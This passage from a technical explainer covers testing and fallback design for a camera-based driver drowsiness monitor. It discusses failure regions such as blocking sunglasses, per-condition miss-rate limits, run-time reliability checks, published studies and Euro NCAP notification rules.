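A laboratory could improve its odds of seeing a miss without many more tests by choosing some conditions deliberately. If it always ran the sleep test with dark sunglasses, five times with different people and glasses, it would see at least one miss 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). But manufacturers would know what to prepare for, so a mixture of fixed and random checks makes more sense than either alone.

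### Adding up conditions by exposure

Once the team has a result for each condition, it can multiply each miss rate by its exposure and add the products, as in the first section. For a safety claim, it should use the upper bounds, not the measured rates. Here is an extreme case:

| All numbers invented | Share of events | Evidence | Upper bound on miss rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking sunglasses | 2% | No tests | 100% | 2.00% |
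| Everything else | 98% | 299 clean tests | 1% | 0.98% |
| Total | 100% | | | 2.98% |

The team can claim an overall miss rate below 3% without testing any blocking sunglasses. The calculation is correct if the 299 tests represent all other events and blocking sunglasses account for 2% of events. If the sunglasses account for 4%, the total bound rises to 4.96%. If the team tests more than one condition, it also has to divide δ among the bounds before adding them.

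Setting a miss rate limit for each condition avoids having to know how often each condition occurs. The overall miss rate is a weighted average of the rates in the individual conditions, so if each of those is below 5%, the overall rate is too, whatever the mix of conditions. Patel and Jung use this argument for weather, and they add that the data within each condition have to resemble operation. The drawback is that a rare condition needs as many tests as a common one, so it has to make up a much larger share of the team's recordings than of operation.

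The overall miss rate can improve even when a change makes a failure region worse. Suppose an update to the invented monitor raises the miss rate behind blocking sunglasses from 40% to 60% but cuts it from 1% to 0.5% for everything else. The overall rate falls from 1.78% to 1.69%.

Still, a serious argument for judging by the total is that releasing a monitor that works for most drivers may prevent more crashes than holding it back until it works for everyone. The drivers it fails are no worse off than without it, as long as they don't depend on it. But a driver who has never heard a warning can't tell whether she has always been alert or the monitor can't read her eyes. And if a hands-free driving mode uses the monitor to check her alertness, she may be worse off, because that mode was designed for a working monitor.

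The sum also uses the fleet's exposure to each condition rather than the individual driver's. If the monitor rarely works for 1% of drivers, such as those with unusually narrow eyes, that adds at most about one percentage point to the total, even though those drivers get almost no use from a feature they paid for.

It therefore makes sense to set two limits in advance, one on the total and one on each group of drivers. The group limit can be looser because small groups are harder to test, but not so loose that a monitor can pass while missing most events in a group. Euro NCAP's requirement that monitors cover the whole range of drivers follows a similar principle, though testing one person per range of eyelid opening gives very little evidence that they do.

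Setting a limit for each listed group doesn't protect people for whom the monitor fails for a reason nobody has listed. If it consistently fails for 3% of drivers, ten randomly chosen volunteers have a 26% chance of including at least one of them, and 100 volunteers have a 95% chance. The team then has to look at the results person by person. Suppose 100 people close their eyes five times each and the monitor misses 15 of the 500 closures, or 3%. The misses may be scattered errors if they come from 15 different people, but if the monitor missed every closure by the same three people, the team should find out what those three have in common before it approves the condition.

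## Acting on a known failure region

Suppose tests confirm that the hypothetical monitor misses 40% of drowsiness events when the driver wears infrared-blocking sunglasses. The team can change the camera or its lighting, add training data, exclude the condition from the operational design domain, or add an independent signal such as steering behaviour. It can also make the system detect the sunglasses during the drive and stop relying on the eye-state classifier. Which of these helps depends mainly on why the monitor fails.

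| Cause | Remedy to try first | What more training data can do |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor never recorded the information | Different lighting or sensor, or an independent source | Teach the model to recognise that it can't see |
| Such inputs were rare in training | More training data of that kind | Often solve the problem |
| The model relies on an accompanying cue | Images in which the cue and the right answer disagree | Help only if they break the link |
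| The correct label is uncertain | A clearer definition, or a decision based on more images | Show how much annotators disagree |

Detecting the condition in operation is a fallback for all four causes, and narrowing the design domain depends on it too.

### Why more data can't reveal a hidden eye

If a lens blocks all near-infrared light from the eye, open and closed eyes behind it produce the same images. Any classifier then labels the same share *r* of both as "closed". It misses 1 − *r* of the closed eyes and mistakes *r* of the open eyes for closed, so the two error rates add up to 100%. Training can change *r* but not this sum, so if retraining halves the miss rate behind such lenses, the team should check whether the false-alert rate has risen by the same number of percentage points.

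A model could overcome this limit only by using other information in the image. *Spatiotemporal Facial Action Unit Detection using Twin Cycle Autoencoders for Driver Monitoring* (2026) measured how well a network recognises small facial movements when sunglasses partly cover the eyes. The network's scores for brow, cheek and eyelid movements fell by 24.6 to 27.7 points out of 100, while two reference scores for the mouth fell by less than 3. The network had no strong substitute in the rest of the image for the signals it lost.

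### More light or a second source

Stronger LEDs help with some lenses. Doubling their output makes up for a lens that transmits 70% of the light in each direction, but a lens that transmits 15% would require 44 times the output. Eye safety and heat rule that out, and reflections on the lens would also become 44 times as bright. A different wavelength may pass through some of these lenses, but it requires new hardware, so cars already on the road can't get it through a software update.

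Suppose a steering signal detects 30% of drowsiness events (an invented figure), independently of the camera, and the car warns if either source detects one. The miss rate for drivers wearing blocking sunglasses then falls from 40% to 28%. To meet the 5% limit, the steering signal would have to detect 87.5% of events on its own.

A second source can also create new misses if a network learns how to combine the two. In *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling*, Qiu, Chi and colleagues (2026) added heart rate and skin conductance to a cabin camera. Their network classifies short stretches of driving as placing high or low demand on the driver, which is a different task from detecting drowsiness. The combined network recognised 228 of the 646 high-demand stretches that the camera-only network had missed. But the published counts imply that it also missed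 240 that the camera-only network had caught, so total misses rose slightly, to 658. False alarms fell from 157 to 3, though the heart rate and skin conductance signals may not be the reason, because a baseline given only the driving scenario had almost the same balanced accuracy as the combined network.

### Training for one condition

More training data is the natural remedy when the image contains enough information but the model has seen too few similar ones. Adding that data can also change results outside the failure region, as Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*. They trained the same drone detector once on clear images and once on a mixture of clear and artificially foggy ones, then tested both versions at ten fog levels.

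The score of the detector trained on clear-sky data fell by 96% between clear sky and the thickest fog, with most of the loss in light to moderate fog. Training on fog improved the score at every fog level, by up to 0.320 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the clear-sky score by 9.1%. It also didn't prevent the score from collapsing in extreme fog, where little information is left to learn from.

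Whether that is a good trade depends on how often there is fog. Assuming the clear-sky score was 0.65, the loss is about 0.06. Even with the largest gain, fog would have to make up 16% of operation before the average score improved. An operator with a separate limit for each condition might accept the loss anyway, provided the detector still meets its limit in clear sky.

The benefit could be smaller in real fog, because the same formula generated the training and test fog. The formula also puts the thickest fog in the middle of the image, where most of the drones appear because the camera operators kept them centred.

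The best training data for a condition may come from a different one. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) added real images of one kind of weather at a time to the training data and tested each resulting model in every kind. For most conditions, images of that condition helped most, but in fog, snow and rain images helped more than fog images. A team therefore can't assume that new data affects only the condition it came from.

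Gains also vary by scene. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) used a larger model's detections to retrain a small one. The standard detection score improved most, by 32.73%, on residential roads in direct sunlight. The unlit highway remained the worst scene for every model tested. The retrained detector's output closely resembled the larger model's, so this method probably passes on the larger model's blind spots.

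Using a separate model for each condition avoids the trade-off with clear-weather performance. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) favours a small set of models, for example one each for clear weather, light fog and moderate fog, because specialised training may bring less benefit in extreme fog. *TTA-DAME* (2025) switches to a night detector when a classifier labels an image as night. Both approaches need a way to select the right model, and if the selection is wrong, a specialised model runs in conditions it wasn't trained for.

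### Run-time monitors that check the image

A run-time monitor checks during operation whether the perception output can be trusted. Unlike a self-test for hardware faults, it has to detect unreliable output even when no component is faulty. The simplest kind checks the image for darkness, low contrast, blur or something covering the lens. *TTA-DAME*, for instance, looks for frames whose brightness is high on average but varies little across the image, which is typical of fog, and raises their contrast.

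Such a check has to examine the eye regions specifically. When a driver wears sunglasses that block the LEDs' light, most of the face is still sharp and well lit, so a score for the whole image would be normal. The invented monitor could instead compare images taken with the LEDs on and off to measure how much of their light returns from each eye region. The occlusion-aware driver monitor by Cañas and colleagues similarly checks whether something covers the face.

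Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a network to estimate how severely each of twelve problems affects a road camera's image, from fog and glare to a blocked lens. With severities *sᵢ* between 0 and 1, a formula combines them into a health score:

H = Π (1 − sᵢ)^kᵢ

The exponent *kᵢ* is larger for more dangerous problems. It is 1.84 for a blocked lens and 0.77 for dark image corners. At a severity of 0.3, a blocked lens alone lowers the score to 0.52, which counts as critical, while dark corners alone lower it to only 0.76. Multiplying the effects of different problems, instead of averaging them, prevents minor problems from hiding a serious one.

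Aher applied the problems artificially to images from the KITTI driving collection, increasing the severity step by step. The estimated score was off by 0.064 on average. For all seven problems that reduced a standard detector's performance by 20%, the estimated score fell below the warning threshold of 0.8 before the detector reached that loss. The lead averaged 0.47 on the severity scale and ranged from 0.1 for motion blur to 0.9 for image compression.

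This lead is less impressive than it seems. The formula makes the score cross 0.8 at a severity between 0.11 and 0.25 for all twelve problems, regardless of how well the detector is performing. The monitor also triggered in the other five problems, where the detector never lost 20%. A monitor that warned at the lowest severity would have an even longer lead, so the lead should be reported with a false-warning rate.

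The network recognised fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2% on real bad-weather images from another collection. This test didn't measure whether it can predict when a detector will fail. Aher acknowledges that no real measurements of severity were available and that each vehicle needs its own thresholds. The monitor processes each image separately, so it can't distinguish lasting dirt from a brief obstruction, and it doesn't cover faults such as a misaligned lens.

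### Monitors that use uncertainty or unfamiliarity

A monitor can also reject outputs when the perception model has low confidence or when several models disagree. This adds little overhead, but it fails when the model is confidently wrong. Patel and Jung also found that a confidence threshold chosen in clear weather may not work in rain. In Aher's comparison, the detector's own confidence tracked its performance fairly closely (a correlation of 0.90) but gave no early warning.

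Qiu and colleagues trained a second, small model to predict whether their driver monitor's answer is correct. The second model uses the monitor's confidence, the disagreement between its camera-only and combined versions, and the quality of the body signals. If the predicted reliability is too low, the system gives no answer and treats the case as a reason to intervene.

| Method | Answers given | High-demand stretches answered "low" |
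|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 17.4% |
| Withhold answers at random | 84% | 14.7% |
| Withhold the least confident answers | 84% | 10.3% |
| Learned reliability model | 84% | 5.3% |

The right test compares methods when they answer the same share of inputs, since any system can reduce its wrong answers by answering less often. The learned model is clearly better than confidence alone at choosing which inputs to answer.

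Still, the reliability model doesn't help the system recognise more high-demand stretches. On average over four training runs, the system misclassified 5.3% of them as low and gave no answer for another 12.7%, a total of 18.0%. Without the reliability model, it misclassified 17.4%. The benefit therefore depends entirely on what the car does when it gets no answer.

The burden on drivers could be heavy. Judging from the published figures, the system withheld its answer in about 39% of the low-demand stretches, which are probably far more common in ordinary driving than in the test data, where high demand made up 89%. Qiu and colleagues also report that thresholds chosen on one set of data drifted on others, especially for certain combinations of person and scenario, a problem they consider unsolved.

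A related approach detects unfamiliar inputs. The monitor turns each image into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from those of the training images. Aher tried a version trained only on clean images. It warned before the detector failed, but with an average lead of 0.19 instead of 0.47, and its correlation with the detector's performance was only 0.60.

Unfamiliar images can be easy to interpret. An unusual scarf may trigger the monitor even though the eyes are perfectly visible. Adding thousands of images of sunglasses that block the eyes to the training set makes such images familiar, but the eyes are still hidden. A team that tries to make up for this missing information with more data could therefore stop the monitor from flagging these images.

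### Rules over named conditions

Engineers can read and check a rule such as "don't rely on the detector on city streets on clear nights if the image is very dark". Salvi and colleagues learned rules of this kind from a car detector's errors on images from the BDD100K collection. Their method builds each group of images around a typical example *p*. An image with conditions *o* belongs to the group to the degree

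μ = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

where ‖o − p‖ is its distance from the example and σ is the spread of the group. An image at distance σ belongs to degree 0.5, and one at twice that distance to degree 0.2. Rules of this kind are called fuzzy because membership is gradual.

Training produced ten groups. The rules predicted unreliable detection in two of them, one on clear nights and one on overcast days, so the researchers excluded both from the operational design domain. The reduced domain contained 87% of the validation images. The researchers then tested the rules as a run-time monitor on these images.

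| Monitor | Hazardous misses flagged, as a share of all images | Hazardous misses not flagged | Needless flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |
| Random | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |

The fuzzy rules rarely interrupted the detector needlessly, but they flagged none of the roughly 11 hazardous misses. This result doesn't fit the abstract's claim of a better increase in safety. The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses, but only by flagging more than three quarters of all images.

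Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little left to gain because the detector already works reliably inside the reduced domain. But by their figures, it missed at least one object in about 41% of those images. The gain was probably small because weather, scene and overall image quality are poor predictors of which particular car a detector will miss. Salvi and colleagues also warn that the rules depend on good condition labels and that a single typical example may represent its group badly. The rules are useful for describing where a detector tends to fail, but this experiment gives no reason to rely on them during a drive.

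### What a flag is worth

Suppose the team adds a check for blocked eyes to the monitor. In this invented example, the check flags 90% of events in which sunglasses block the eyes and 3% of other events. Within each condition, it flags events the monitor missed and events the monitor detected equally often.

| Per 10,000 drowsiness events | Blocking sunglasses | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
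| Events | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 180 | 294 | 474 |
| Missed and flagged | 72 | 3 | 75 |
| Missed without a flag | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Detected, but flagged | 108 | 291 | 399 |

Unannounced misses fall from 1.78% to about 1.03% of all events. Behind blocking sunglasses they fall from 40% to 4%, which is within the 5% limit. The check flags 4.7% of events, and 62% of those flags (294 of 474) are needless because the driver isn't wearing blocking sunglasses. Blocking sunglasses are rare, so flagging 3% of the events without them produces more flags than flagging 90% of the events with them.

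The last row matters most for deciding how the monitor should respond to a flag. If the monitor withheld all output whenever the check raised a flag, it would suppress 399 correct warnings to announce 75 misses. It should withhold only the conclusion that the driver is awake. If the classifier reports closed eyes for three seconds, the car should sound the warning even when there is a flag, unless false alerts in the flagged condition are intolerable.

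The 4% is also an average over drivers. If the check always fails to detect the same kind of lens, drivers who wear that lens still face a 40% miss rate and never receive a notice.

### What the driver is told

Euro NCAP calls a driver monitor "degraded" when a subsystem becomes fully unavailable. For example, if eye tracking stops but head tracking continues, the monitor can't detect glances made without turning the head. Euro NCAP calls the monitor "non-functional" when the entire system becomes fully unavailable.

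For dark sunglasses, a hand at the top of the wheel and three other obstructions, the requirement is "Inform if not functional". The car must notify the driver by sight, sound or both within ten seconds after the obstruction appears. The sound may come only once per journey. A visual notice must stay on or return every ten minutes while the monitor is not functional. This is stricter than the EU rule for distraction warnings, which accepts written information about such conditions.

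On a strict reading, the rule doesn't cover a system that is degraded but still partly working. If sunglasses disable the eye tracking but not the head tracking, the driver may get no notice that the system can no longer recognise closed eyes. The same gap applies to a monitor that misses 40% of events.

The timing is reasonable for sunglasses because a driver usually wears them for minutes or hours. She has to get the notice while she is awake, so the check must respond to the lenses rather than wait for a drowsiness event, which may last only four seconds.

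When a car cannot determine its driver's state, it can also respond without telling her anything. Euro NCAP rewards cars that give collision warnings or brake at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted or impaired driver, and manufacturers may demonstrate the benefit with the driver's state "unknown". At 100 km/h, a car travels 5.6 metres in 200 milliseconds.

### When a display stays silent

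Few studies have measured whether production cars report their own perception problems. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does so for lane keeping, which steers the car to stay in its lane. The paper analyses 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 vehicle models from three manufacturers. These cars' dashboards show whether the system detects the lane markings.

Nobody recorded whether the markings were visible to the car's camera, so the researchers compared three imperfect signals: the dashboard status, the confidence of a separate windscreen camera, and the driver's steering. A statistical model estimates how often each signal is right from how often the signals agree, assuming their errors are independent.

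The model estimates that the display reported "not detected" in only 47% of the seconds with degraded visibility (95% interval 34% to 62%). In a direct count, the display reported a problem in 45% of the seconds in which the separate camera had low confidence. In half of the low-confidence periods lasting at least two seconds, the display never reported a problem. When it did, it usually did so at once, so waiting longer would not have helped.

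When something covered the markings, the display reported "not detected" in about 30% of seconds, compared with 20% for clear markings. The odds ratio is 1.94 (95% interval 0.79 to 4.76), so the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease in the odds of a "not detected" report to an almost fivefold increase. The overall figure also combines a rise in the odds for Toyota with a fall for Honda.

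When the display showed "detected" but the separate camera had low confidence and the driver was barely steering, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when both signals indicated good detection. This is an association, and some of the extra variation may be measurement noise, because the position comes from the same separate camera, whose readings are noisier when its confidence is low. The recordings come from a collection of difficult drives, so the problem should be less frequent in everyday driving.

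### Warnings, alarm fatigue and switching off

The usual argument for a quiet display is that drivers learn to ignore one that shows needless notices. If the invented check flags 3% of ordinary driving time, in ten-second stretches, a driver without sunglasses gets about 11 notices an hour. Yang and colleagues cite research suggesting that repeated nuisance alerts lead drivers to discount a signal or switch the function off.

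Drivers who switch the monitor off lose the warnings that work. The invented check flags 75 misses per 10,000 events, while the monitor detects 9,822 events. If the check's notices led just 0.8% of drivers to switch the monitor off, the lost warnings would outnumber the flagged misses. Each notice is also worth less than a warning, because it doesn't wake the driver.

Euro NCAP limits this risk by requiring that the monitor be on at the start of every journey and that turning it off take more than a single brief button press. These requirements do little about drivers who leave the monitor on and ignore it.

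The lane-keeping study suggests that one display can report more degraded driving than another while giving fewer false warnings. Honda's display reported 79% of degraded seconds and wrongly reported a problem in only 2% of the others. Toyota's reported 46% of degraded seconds and wrongly reported a problem in 25% of the others. Honda's figures come from one model on different roads, so they can't be used to rank the manufacturers.

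A sensible design for the hypothetical monitor would wait several seconds to confirm that the eyes are blocked, sound one tone, and then leave a small symbol on. The message should name the cause, because a driver who reads only "limited function" may not know to take off her sunglasses. For a hands-free mode, the system can block activation instead.

### Retesting after each model update

Any update can move the edges of a failure region or create a new one, so the team has to retest every listed condition, not just the one it tried to fix. Replaying stored recordings makes this practical. Running the old and new versions on the same events also reveals changes that don't show up in the totals. Suppose the old version misses 30 of 500 recorded events and the new one misses 20. The new version may have fixed 18 misses and introduced 8. If 6 of those 8 involve drivers with narrow eyes, the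 update has probably made the model worse for those drivers, even though it misses fewer events overall.

Recordings lose their value as evidence once the team uses them for training. Repeated testing also makes them weaker evidence, because the more versions the team tries, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. The team should keep some recordings for the final check only and regularly add recordings of new people. A new LED, lens or exposure setting changes the images, so the old recordings no longer represent what the camera will see.

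The run-time monitor also needs retesting after an update. Rules learned from one detector's errors may not describe the next one's, though the fuzzy rules by Salvi and colleagues can be updated with a retrained model's results. Aher's health score doesn't use the detector's output, but a new detector may fail earlier or later on the severity scale, which changes how much margin a warning gives. If an update makes the monitor in the invented example reliable behind lightly tinted lenses, the team should remove any notice about those lenses.
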